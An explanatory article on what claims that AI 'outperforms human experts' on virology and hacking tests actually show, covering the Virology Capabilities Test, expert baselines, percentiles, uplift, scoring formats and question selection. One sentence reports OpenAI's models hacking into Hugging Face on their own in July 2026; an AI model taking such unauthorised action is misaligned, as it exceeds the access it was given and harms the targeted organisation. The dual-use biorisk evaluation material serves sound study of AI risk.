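# "Outperforms human experts": what headlines about AI virology and cyber tests do and do not show

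## What does "outperforms human experts" claim?

Journalists, AI companies and government bodies say that an AI system "outperforms human experts" when it gets a better result than human specialists on some test. Some of these tests cover virology and computer hacking, where a specialist's skill can also do great harm. In April 2025, the magazine TIME published Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, about a test on which language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) had beaten PhD-level virologists. *For €15 an hour, an AI agent outperforms human hackers, study shows* (Desmarais, 2025), published on the broadcaster Euronews's website on 15 December, made a similar claim about hacking.

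A reader who knows neither field will probably conclude that anyone with a chatbot now has the help of a virologist or a professional hacker, and so an expert's ability to do damage. Chow comes close to saying this in his opening paragraph, where he moves from the models' results to the possibility that non-experts could use the models to "create deadly bioweapons". Whether the conclusion follows depends on what the researchers measured.

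### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A school spelling test is a benchmark because every pupil gets the same twenty words and each word is marked right or wrong. The teacher uses those twenty words to judge how well the pupils can spell in general. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a "phenomenon", the ability somebody wants to measure. In GSM8K, one of the paper's examples, the task is a set of school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is mathematical reasoning in several steps. The paper uses the term "construct validity" for how far a score supports statements about the phenomenon.

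Chow's story is based on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. It has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments and how to fix it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* reports that OpenAI's model o3 had an accuracy (the share of questions answered correctly) of 43.8%, while human virologists averaged 22.1%. The 22.1% is the expert baseline, the score that a stated group of human experts reached under stated conditions. One condition was that the virologists had internet access, according to eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns*.

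The newsletter also reports that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialties. This is a different kind of number, a percentile, which gives the share of tested experts whom the model outscored. It doesn't show how many questions the model answered correctly. In fact, o3 got more than half of them wrong, but the virologists it beat did even worse. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published by Hindustan Times in May 2026, reports that the latest models score 55% to 61%.

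In a small group, one person can change a percentile considerably. In the study that Desmarais covered, an AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself with software tools) called ARTEMIS searched a Stanford University network for security holes alongside ten professionals, and came second. Gray Swan's post about the study, *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, describes this as "outperforming 90% of human participants", which means nine people. If the researchers had recruited one more hacker as good as the winner, the figure would have dropped to 82%.

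The UK government's AI Security Institute covers two years of its testing in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. In that report, the best models score almost 90% higher than human experts at troubleshooting experiments. The experts scored 44%, so the models scored a little over 80%. Depending on the article, "90 per cent" can therefore mean a share of people, a share of questions, or the relative gap between two scores.

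Knowledge is dual-use when it can serve both legitimate work and harm. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, explains that the same information can be used to make a bioweapon or to make an antidote or vaccine. The overlap is even closer in hacking, where defenders and intruders both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it.

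A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle biological or chemical material rather than work on a computer. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down. For example, a baker can feel when dough has been kneaded enough but would struggle to describe that feeling in a recipe. The VCT's questions are meant to test this kind of knowledge. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, who helped make the test, told Chow that such knowledge includes material that experienced colleagues pass on in person.

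Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with their other resources, usually the internet. If beginners bake an edible loaf three times in ten with a cookbook and a search engine, and six times in ten when they can also ask a chatbot, the chatbot has given them uplift. To measure it, researchers have to compare how people do with and without the model. A model's own benchmark score doesn't measure uplift. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, whom Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* quotes, began a February 2026 study of novices by noting that models were improving on biology benchmarks but that it was still unclear whether they gave novices any uplift.

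### Four claims in one sentence

With these terms in hand it is easier to see how much the phrase leaves open. "AI outperforms human experts" can mean any of the following:

- The test claim: the model scored higher than some experts on a particular test.
- The knowledge claim: the model knows more about the subject than experts do.
- The job claim: the model can do an expert's job.
- The novice claim: the model lets a person who is not an expert do an expert's job.

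The test claim is true of both studies as long as it includes the word "some". One of the ten professionals beat ARTEMIS, and Desmarais's first sentence has "most human hackers", though her headline has only "human hackers". Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reported a similar split in August 2026 from challenges run by the training company Hack The Box. Teams with AI help were faster, but the top human team solved more. The word "experts" is also loose. The institute's baseline for biology and chemistry questions came from people with doctorates or an equivalent background, and its example of an equivalent is four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that policy background may know little about cell culture.

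The Center for AI Safety writes that the VCT results "suggest" that AI has surpassed human experts in practical virology knowledge. For that to hold, the 322 questions would have to be a fair sample of what virologists know. Bean and colleagues treat any benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions, and they warn that how researchers pick the sample strongly affects what conclusions a score can support. Virologists also know much that nobody has tried to turn into a question with one right answer.

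Both headlines suggest the job claim, Chow's with "in the Lab" and Desmarais's with an hourly rate (ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, against $60 for a professional). For the VCT, the models answered written questions, some with pictures, and did not handle viruses. This is normal in the field, since fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. The UK AI Security Institute calls knowledge "far from sufficient" for a model to match the lab support that PhD researchers give, so it also tests how well models write experimental protocols and troubleshoot. The institute's cyber time-horizon tests include only some of the capabilities that a real attack needs, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

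ARTEMIS comes nearer to supporting a job claim. According to *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, it worked on a live network of about 8,000 machines and found nine genuine vulnerabilities, and 82% of the reports it submitted were valid. Finding vulnerabilities is part of a penetration tester's job, but only part, and Desmarais notes that the agent missed some flaws that the humans caught and needed hints before it found them.

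The claim that models help novices is about both the model and the person using it, so it needs evidence about both. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports in one sentence that models outperform PhD-level researchers on knowledge tests and that they help non-experts succeed at lab work. The second finding had to come from studies in which novices did the lab work, not from knowledge tests, and such studies have so far given mixed results. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, from June 2026, makes the claim about novices in its headline, but the relevant sentence in the article is about questions on lab procedures.

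### A driving-theory exam

Suppose a town asks forty taxi drivers to sit the theory exam for learners, with no time to revise. A seventeen-year-old who has studied the handbook for a month but has never driven sits it with them. She gets 47 questions out of 50 right, the drivers average 39, and she beats 36 of the forty. If the local paper reports that a teenager outperforms 90% of professional drivers, its figure will be correct.

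She knows more than the drivers about what the exam covers, such as stopping distances and the meaning of rare signs. But they know which junction ices over first and what a van looks like just before it pulls out without signalling, and the exam had no questions on either. They will also have lost some marks on rules they once learned and have not needed in twenty years.

The exam didn't test whether she can drive a taxi, which is why licensing authorities also set a practical test. Her 47 marks are mild evidence that she can, since knowing the rules helps a driver, but they don't measure her steering, judgement of speed or nerves.

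She might instead sit in the passenger seat and talk a friend, who has never driven either, across town in rush hour. Success would depend on how clearly she explains, how well the friend handles the controls, whether he can describe a problem in time to avoid a collision, and whether he notices when her advice is wrong. The exam measured none of these. Being able to drive well herself wouldn't settle the matter either, since an experienced taxi driver may teach badly and a patient person with no licence may really help a learner. So the novice claim can be false when the job claim is true, and vice versa.

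Comparing the VCT to a driving theory exam is unfair in one respect. A theory exam mostly tests what is in the handbook, whereas the VCT's makers chose problems that a web search does not solve. In Donoughe's description of a typical question, someone is growing a particular virus in a particular cell type, under stated conditions and for a stated time, and wants to know what has most likely gone wrong. Good answers to such questions would be useful to someone with a failed experiment, which is the best reason to think that a high VCT score has some bearing on the novice claim. But the person who wrote the question had already picked out the facts that matter. A beginner with a dish of dead cells has to work out which facts those are before asking, and then has to carry out the answer by hand.

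The wider claims could still be true, and evidence for them can come from sources other than tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face on their own, which is evidence of what models can do on a real network, whatever their test scores. The Irish Times counts the hack among the causes of the current worry about biology.

### Why testers compare models with experts at all

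The comparison supports little by itself, but developers and government institutes have two good reasons to keep making it.

A raw score means very little by itself. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, gives the example of a model that scores 60% on a benchmark. A reader cannot tell from this how much real-world risk there is. Similarly, o3's 43.8% on the VCT looks low by itself but is about twice the virologists' 22.1%. McCaslin and colleagues accept comparisons with other models where a human baseline is not feasible, but warn that as those models improve, each new one looks unremarkable beside the last, and abilities can reach a worrying level without any single comparison showing a large change. Human performance is a more stable baseline. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026),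 a developer's description of its own model, uses one, giving experts' 21.1% accuracy as the "human reference" for the VCT questions that need no images. However, only 32.4% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review had a human baseline.

The other reason is that a shortage of expertise has helped to keep biological attacks rare. Few people want to commit mass murder, few could build a biological weapon, and the two groups rarely overlap, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes. Donoughe told Chow that a major reason past attempts at bioweapons failed was that the people behind them lacked the right expertise. In a June 2026 open letter quoted by The Decoder, technology executives and scientists see "a real possibility" that AI will erode these knowledge barriers. If a lack of expertise is what stops attackers, it matters a good deal whether AI can supply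 it, and comparing AI with experts is an obvious way to start finding out.

McCaslin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both treat a model as high risk if it can give a malicious novice uplift towards chemical or biological weapons, which is the novice claim. They think a human baseline can indicate whether such uplift is possible, and so a test of the model came to be used as evidence about its users. Inferring actual uplift from that test assumes that an attacker mainly lacks answers. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, doubts that answers are enough. He told the Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting DNA or RNA into cells and hoping for a virus.

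Developers have acted before the question is settled. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Results such as those on the VCT influenced these decisions, according to the same article. "Could no longer rule out" is a much weaker statement than the novice claim, but a company can reasonably spend money on safeguards because of it.

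## How did a language model come to beat 94% of virologists?

SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC built the Virology Capabilities Test to find out whether language models could give practical help to someone whose experiment had failed. The models were already good at what Donoughe, in his interview with Chow, calls "academic style information".

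### What the questions cover

PhD-level virologists wrote and checked the 322 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety, which calls them "Google-proof". SecureBio lists the topics as isolating viruses, manipulating them genetically, growing cells and tissue, and finding out why an experiment went wrong. The writers left out general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous, which leaves virology methods with dual-use potential.

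Some questions include an image, because virologists have to judge much of their work by eye. SecureBio publishes scores for both the full set and the text-only questions, so "a VCT score" can mean either.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, compared the VCT with the two other biology benchmarks that AI companies cited most often. They thought the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) was close to a science quiz. A section of the other benchmark, LAB-Bench, asks the model to find errors planted in published laboratory protocols, but Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. They rated the VCT as substantially more informative about real risk than either, mainly because its makers set out to test tacit knowledge.

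They also describe a limit that applies to any written test. Some tacit knowledge is "somatic", meaning that it is a physical skill learned through practice, and multiple-choice questions generally don't test it. The VCT can only test know-how that a virologist can put into words, or recognise in someone else's words, when a question prompts her. It doesn't measure how steadily she handles a pipette.

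A question can be "Google-proof" even if the information needed to answer it is written down, because a search engine finds pages one at a time. A model may be able to combine hints scattered across many texts, which could explain how it picked up knowledge that people seldom write down. This explanation is a guess, but the growth in models' practical knowledge is well documented. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Chow that earlier models had plenty of theoretical knowledge but lacked practical knowledge, and that the newer ones were acquiring "a concerning amount" of it.

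### All or nothing

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that models and people answered in the same format. Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones.

Here is a made-up question about bread in the same format. A loaf came out flat and dense. The baker used fresh yeast, let the dough rise for an hour in a kitchen at 14 °C, and baked it at the usual temperature. Which of these statements are true?

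- The dough needed more time in such a cool room.
- The yeast was too old.
- A hotter oven would have solved the problem.
- A warmer spot would have helped the dough to rise.

The first and the last are true. A person who ticks only the first gets no mark, and neither does a person who ticks both true statements and the one about the yeast. Zhang and colleagues also scored partly right answers by counting how many ticks a person would have to add or remove to reach the correct set. The percentages in the headlines don't include this partial credit.

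This format explains why the scores look so low. On ordinary multiple-choice questions with four options, a person who guesses gets 25%, which is more than the virologists' 22.1%. On the VCT, a question with four statements allows 16 combinations of ticks, so a guesser has about a 6% chance of getting it right, and a question with ten statements allows 1,024. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people with little biology training who had only the internet to help them scored 5.1%. The virologists did about four times as well, so their low average doesn't mean that they were guessing.

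All-or-nothing scoring also makes differences look larger. If a virologist judges each of a question's six statements correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, her chance of getting all six right is 0.78⁶, or about 22%. At 87% per statement, her chance would be about 43%. The virologists and o3 actually scored close to these two figures. On these assumptions, o3 gets twice as many complete questions right because it is nine percentage points better on each statement. The figures are only a rough guide, because the real questions vary in length and a person who misreads a question will probably get several of its statements wrong.

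Whether strict scoring is right depends on how people would use the answers. A virologist who knows which part of a partly right answer to ignore can still get some help from it, so the 43.8% score understates o3's usefulness to her. Someone who can't tell which part is wrong may repeat the experiment with a new mistake.

### The virologists' side

The people who set the expert baseline had a PhD in virology or were working towards one, according to eWeek. The Hindustan Times says there were "three dozen" of them and calls them "leading experts", which overstates the standing of any who were still doctoral students.

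Each virologist answered questions only from their declared areas of expertise, so none of them took the whole test. They hadn't seen the questions before and had 15 to 30 minutes for each one. They could use the internet and any other resource except language models and colleagues.

Some of these conditions favoured the virologists. They answered questions in their own specialties, while o3 had to answer questions from every specialty, and 15 minutes is a long time for one exam question. The ban on consulting colleagues worked against them, since a virologist would normally ask a colleague about a failed experiment.

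The virologists averaged 22.1% under these conditions. o3 scored 43.8%, which means it got about 141 of the 322 questions right and 181 wrong. Someone who relied on its answers without being able to check them would have received a wrong or incomplete answer more often than a correct one.

The other leading models scored lower than o3, but the Center for AI Safety reports that all but one beat the virologists' average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. The June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released ten months before TIME ran its story, also beat that average, with 26.9%. The October 2024 version scored 33.6%.

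### Where the 94% comes from

o3's average covers all 322 questions, while each virologist answered only some of them. A virologist whose specialty had the hardest questions would therefore look worse than she is next to o3's overall score. The percentile avoids this problem because the researchers compared o3 with each virologist on the questions from that person's field.

The 94% figure is the share of virologists in the group whom o3 outscored. Each virologist's score was compared with o3's score on questions in that virologist's field. For example, if a virologist got 5 of 20 questions right and o3 got 9 of the 20 right, o3 outscored her.

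If "three dozen" means exactly 36, then o3 outscored 34 of the virologists, because 33 would round to 92% and 35 to 97%. The newspaper may have rounded the number of virologists, but for any group of 31 to 36 people, 94% means all but two.

o3 outscored 34 of the 36 virologists, but 36 is a small sample. If they were drawn at random from a large population of similar virologists, o3 could plausibly outscore anywhere from about 82% to 98% of that population, based on a 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of the uncertainty in a percentage. Even at the lower end, o3 would outscore a large majority. But the interval accounts only for chance in sampling, and it can't correct for any way in which the 36 differ from virologists in general.

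Each virologist's score is also uncertain. The imaginary virologist with 5 right out of 20 scored 25%, and two more lucky answers would have raised that to 35%. The problem was extreme in World Class Bio, a SecureBio benchmark of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on it in April 2026, the model outscored every expert but one, who had answered just two questions. SecureBio still placed the model in the 100th percentile, which is sensible because two answers are too few to measure an expert's skill. The same caution should apply when an expert loses to the model on a handful of questions.

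### Twenty-seven models on eight benchmarks

A single test can happen to suit a particular model. A month after the VCT came out, *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models on eight benchmarks covering molecular biology, genetics, cloning (copying and joining DNA), virology and biosecurity. The models dated from November 2022 to April 2025, and each took every benchmark ten times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

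For the VCT, Justen used only the text questions, and o3 again did about twice as well as the expert virologists, so its lead didn't depend on reading images. The best model score on these questions had more than quadrupled in two and a half years, which means the best model at the start scored less than about half as well as the virologists.

Several models also matched or beat experts on other benchmarks, including the biology questions in GPQA (a set of very hard science questions) and the WMDP, and the cloning section of LAB-Bench. The Center for AI Safety, which helped build the VCT, also led the work on the WMDP, but other groups wrote GPQA and LAB-Bench. That makes it unlikely that o3's result came from some peculiarity of the VCT. These other tests are weaker evidence of practical skill, however. Ho and Berg found the WMDP and LAB-Bench further from real laboratory problems than the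 VCT, and the models' scores on most such tests had risen so fast that they had little room left to improve.

Justen also found that prompting a model to write out its reasoning step by step did little to raise its scores. The extended reasoning built into some newer models, which lets them work on a problem longer before answering, usually did help.

On three of the sets, scores levelled off well below 100%. Justen suspects that errors in the questions or their official answers kept models from scoring higher. The VCT wasn't one of the three, and its best scores were still rising, but even a perfect virologist might not score 100% on it.

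### Virologists in teams

The experts who set the baseline could not consult colleagues, so it did not show how well they would do as a group. Before the test was public, SecureBio was already planning to measure this. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant, awarded in March 2025, for a study of how experts do on the VCT when they work together. Open Philanthropy reasoned that a comparison with a group helps put the abilities of new models in context.

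A team would probably do much better than its members do alone, and the scoring rule makes the effect larger. The virologist above, who judges 78% of statements correctly, gets 22% of six-statement questions right. If three such virologists vote on every statement and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 88% of the time, and the team gets about 45% of the questions completely right. With five virologists, the figure is about 63%. Real colleagues share some misconceptions, which would lower these numbers, but they also talk to each other and can bring in different specialties, which would raise them.

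On this rough calculation, three average virologists would reach about 43.8%, o3's score in April 2025, by voting. The only published result for real teams is secondhand. The Hindustan Times called the latest models' scores of 55% to 61% in May 2026 "on a par with" teams of the top human virologists, but gave no score for the teams. If that is right, the teams scored more than twice as high as the average virologist working alone, and they would have beaten o3 in April 2025, when it outscored 94% of individual virologists.

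A state weapons programme or a large laboratory has teams, so a model that equals one good virologist adds less there than it might for a person working alone. By the spring of 2026, according to the newspaper, the best models had caught up with the teams too.

### Scores in 2026

SecureBio now puts all models through the same standardised procedure and publishes the results on a dashboard. It also tests some of OpenAI's models before release. It had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block risky biological requests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the successor, which OpenAI released to a limited set of organisations on 26 June. The filters were off for those tests too. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio controlled the method.

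The *Virology Capabilities Test* page on LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, gives a further score for the only model it lists, Grok-4.1 Thinking from Elon Musk's company xAI.

| Who took the test | Date | Score | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists, each in their own field | April 2025 | 22.1% | The test's makers |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | The test's makers |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
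| "The latest models" | May 2026 | 55% to 61% | Unknown (reported by the Hindustan Times) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | SecureBio |
| Grok-4.1 Thinking | No date | 61.0% | Unknown (listed by LLM Stats) |

In April 2026, SecureBio said GPT-5.5's 52.0% was the highest score of any model it had tested, but a month later the Hindustan Times reported that the latest models scored 55% to 61%. Either someone other than SecureBio ran the later tests, or the models answered a different set of questions.

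The top of the newspaper's range is the same as the score on LLM Stats, which describes the VCT as a text benchmark. The most likely explanation, though not a certain one, is that the 61% is for the questions without images, while SecureBio's 52.0% is for the full set. xAI's documentation for Grok 4.6 also lists a "Biosecurity VCT" next to the ordinary VCT, so the name alone doesn't show which questions a model has answered.

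The version of a model and the software around it also affect the score. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on World Class Bio in April. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio gives the new model 68% on the same benchmark, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for the older model. The two scores for nominally the same model differ by about six points, nearly as much as the gap between 54% and 61% on the VCT. Such gaps are a poor basis for ranking models unless the same people tested the models in the same way.

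SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0% plus or minus 0.3. A margin that small can only reflect differences between repeated runs on the same 322 questions. The score could easily be up to five points higher or lower on a new set of 322 equally difficult questions. The model's lead over the individual virologists is far too large for this to matter, but a difference between 52% and 54% could be due to the choice of questions.

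Scores also depend on how the tester treats refusals. GPT-5.5 refused none of the VCT questions, but other models have refused most of a related SecureBio benchmark, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which deals with viruses of particular concern. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of it. A tester who counts refusals as wrong answers will give such a model a very low score, which is closer to what an ordinary user would get from it. Leaving refusals out may produce a very high score, which is closer to what the model knows.

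In Zhang and colleagues' study, experts averaged 31.0% on that benchmark and 32.5% on a similar one for molecular biology. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and 56.2%. These results show that the models' lead extends beyond the VCT's original 322 questions, but they are not independent confirmation, because SecureBio modelled both tests on the VCT.

GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to outscore every expert who had taken the VCT, and the second from any company, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's models took about a year to outscore the last few virologists, and in that time the accuracy of its best model rose by only eight points. The percentile cannot go any higher, but GPT-5.6 Sol still got nearly half the questions wrong.

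## What makes a comparison with experts fair?

The virologists' score of 22.1%, like any expert baseline, depends on choices the test's makers made in advance, such as whom to recruit and how long to give them. Different choices would have changed that score and made o3 look better or worse by comparison, even though the model was the same.

### The "superhuman" language tests

Researchers who build software for human language ran into this problem some years before the VCT. One of their main benchmarks was SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks. By 2023 the human baseline had fallen to eighth place on its leaderboard, and many people called the leading systems superhuman. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines where the human scores came from.

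The best systems beat the human score on six of the ten tasks. But on almost all of them, people answered only a small part of the test. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered 100 questions, or 3% of the number the systems answered. They scored 89.0%, and the best system scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the human score is about six points either way, so chance alone could explain that lead.

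The answer keys also had mistakes. For one question about what changes the motion of a moving object, the key marked "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so a person who answers consistently must lose a mark. A system trained on similar questions may do better, because it can pick up accidental patterns in how the key was written. Declerck and colleagues also cite a question-answering system whose accuracy dropped from 76% to below 2% on questions where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

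Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman ability, but that nobody could rule it out either, because no one had run a proper comparison.

### Who the experts are

Comparing a model with less expert people lowers the baseline and makes the model look better. Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, pooled 83 studies of AI models that diagnose patients. According to the summary in *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries*, the models were right 52.1% of the time on average, no different from non-expert physicians but 15.8 percentage points below expert physicians. A newspaper could have used the same data for the headline "AI as good as doctors" or "Doctors beat AI". Those models are now old, but newer ones can still be compared with either group of doctors.

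*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a much broader baseline, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That suits its purpose of comparing AI with people in general. But on the VCT, this baseline would make almost any model look highly capable, since the people with little biology training in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 5.1%.

A fair comparison gives experts questions in their own field. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of experiments, matched people to questions this way. Matching raises the human baseline; without it, a model can win just because no person specialises in everything. The baseline group was also separate from the experts who helped build the test, which matters because a question's author already knows the answer.

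The research organisation Epoch AI couldn't fully match its experts to the subjects tested when it set a human baseline for FrontierMath, its benchmark of 300 very hard mathematics problems. About forty people, some specialists and some exceptional undergraduates, competed in eight teams of four or five in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 March 2025 (date from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*). According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects, so the average team score is probably a little too low.

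The way researchers recruit experts can raise or lower the human baseline. Experts who all come from one research group, for example, will share its strengths and blind spots. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose such recruitment details, along with each expert group's qualifications and fields.

### How many there are

A small group of experts makes the result unreliable. Suppose experts' individual scores typically lie about ten points from their average. The average of four experts then has a margin of error of about ten points, and the average of 36 experts about three. Chance is as likely to raise the experts' average as to lower it, but "AI beats experts" is the more newsworthy outcome, so the public will hear more often about the cases where chance lowered it.

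Comparisons with small groups of experts are common. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a review of AI in cancer care, found that each model was compared with an average of 12 clinicians, with a range from 1 to 109. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) describe a study that claimed to exceed human performance at classifying images based on a comparison with one person.

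In a systematic review and checklist on human baselines, Wei and colleagues (2025) list small samples as a common fault. They recommend calculating before the study how many people are needed to detect a difference of a given size. McCaslin and colleagues cite the paper for much of their own advice.

### Pay, time and tools

Unlike a model, people get tired and bored as a test goes on, and badly paid people may not try very hard to begin with. This lowers the human baseline, which McCaslin and colleagues warn could lead a developer to overstate a model's risk.

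Pay for SuperGLUE's human baselines ranged from $3.60 an hour on one reading task to $23.75 on others, and for some tasks nobody reported it. On one of those tasks, people got 18.2% of simple true-or-false judgements wrong. Declerck and colleagues suspect that pay was part of the reason, though they can't show it.

Epoch AI offered its teams prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400, and paid the other participants $150 each. Such prizes should raise the human baseline, but they can also influence which problems people work on. Teams earned two points for an advanced problem and one for a general problem, plus an extra point for each subject in which they solved at least one problem. A team trying to win had reason to spend time on a hard problem worth more points, but Epoch AI compared the teams with the model by the share of problems solved.

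*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, did more to help its experts perform well. It recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before they saw their task in detail. This sets a higher bar than a busy expert would reach unprepared.

Short time limits usually favour the model. On SQuAD, an older reading test, the researchers advised people to answer five questions in two minutes. In the FrontierMath competition, the human teams had four and a half hours for 23 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. Epoch AI thinks people might have done substantially better with more time. It points to work on machine-learning tasks in which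 people kept improving after the AI had levelled off.

There is no neutral time limit, so the right one depends on what the comparison is for. For tests of dangerous abilities, McCaslin and colleagues follow Wei and colleagues in recommending conditions like those of a potential attacker. Someone whose experiment has failed may have weeks to think about it, which is far longer than the VCT's 15 to 30 minutes. (In hacking tests, the time that people need often serves as the measure of a task's difficulty, so a mistake there affects every score.)

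Taking away tools that experts normally use also lowers the baseline. Most recent comparisons allow the internet but ban AI. This is sensible, because a comparison with virologists who use chatbots would partly compare AI with AI, but it means the baseline describes an expert of a few years ago. As a compromise, *TasteVal* gave models and people the same computing budget, time and AI assistant to write their code, but required people to design the experiments and interpret the results themselves. Typing slowly therefore puts a person at little disadvantage, and the comparison comes closer to measuring judgement alone.

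### One person, a team or the best answer

The FrontierMath competition produced several human baselines from one afternoon. o4-mini solved 5 of the 23 problems, or 22%. The average team solved 19%, so the model beat that average by less than one problem. But the teams' scores generally ranged from 13% to 26%, or three to six problems, which suggests that at least one team beat the model. If a problem counts as solved when any of the eight teams solved it, the human score is about 35%.

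Epoch AI thinks the fairest figure for the competition is between 20% and 30%. The average is too low because of the missing specialists, and the 35% figure is too high because it gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. By that measure, o4-mini was roughly level with the teams.

*TasteVal* has at least two people attempt each task and uses the best attempt as its baseline. This baseline is higher than what any one of them might achieve across all the tasks. Beating it is harder than beating the average expert, although a headline would probably describe both in the same words.

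Combining people's answers by majority vote also raises the human baseline. SuperGLUE's human scores came from votes on most tasks, but on one task the researchers averaged the individual scores instead. People still beat the machines on that task, and a vote might have widened their lead.

### Answer format, instructions and attempts

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) shows how much the VCT's format can affect scores. OpenAI's report on o3 used an early version of the test in which the model had to pick one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. When SecureBio tested both models in the harder, all-or-nothing format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden o3's improvement over o1, perhaps because both models were already near the highest score it allowed.

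The virologists' 22.1% comes from the harder format, while o3's 59% comes from the easier one. Comparing the two makes the model look almost three times as good as the experts, but on the same format it did twice as well. The same mismatch arose when Reed and colleagues added human scores to a chart from Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had used the easier format, but the only virology baseline available was from the harder one. They note this under the chart, but a reader who copies only the numbers will miss it.

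A model can also lose marks for formatting even when its answer is right. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a particular layout.

Experts and models should get the same instructions, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends also giving them the same worked examples, response format and tools. *SciPredict* had its experts answer every question twice, first without background material and then with it, to match the two rounds the models had completed.

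The number of attempts is easier to overlook. Some evidence suggests that each doubling of the number of tries adds about the same amount to the share of problems a model solves at least once. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* tested this with 32 runs of GPT-5. Comparing a model's best result from 32 runs with a person's only attempt favors the model. A tester looking for danger may still want to know that best result, since an attacker can ask the same question many times, but the attacker would then have to work out which answer was right.

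### Which questions stay in the test

Writers of a benchmark usually throw out some of their draft questions. This can reverse the result even if everything else is fair.

Suppose test writers start with 100 questions. Experts answer 60% correctly and a model answers 45%, so the experts are clearly better. The writers then keep only the 40 questions that the experts found hardest, on which the experts score 20%. If the model's errors are unrelated to the experts' errors, it will still get about 45% of these questions right and so outscore the experts.

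| Questions (invented) | Experts correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60 (60%) | 45 (45%) |
| The 40 that the writers keep | 8 (20%) | 18 (45%) |
| The 60 that they drop | 52 (87%) | 27 (45%) |

On the published test, the model "more than doubles" the experts' score. The model and the experts are unchanged, and the headline's numbers are all correct.

Dropping easy questions is normal practice because they don't help to tell strong models apart, so the writers needn't have meant to mislead anyone. The experts' 20% may also be partly bad luck. If the writers used the same experts' answers to select the questions and to set the baseline, some of the 40 will be questions those experts got wrong by chance, and a new group of experts would score somewhat higher. But most of the distortion would remain, because the questions really are harder for experts and, in this example, no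 harder than usual for the model.

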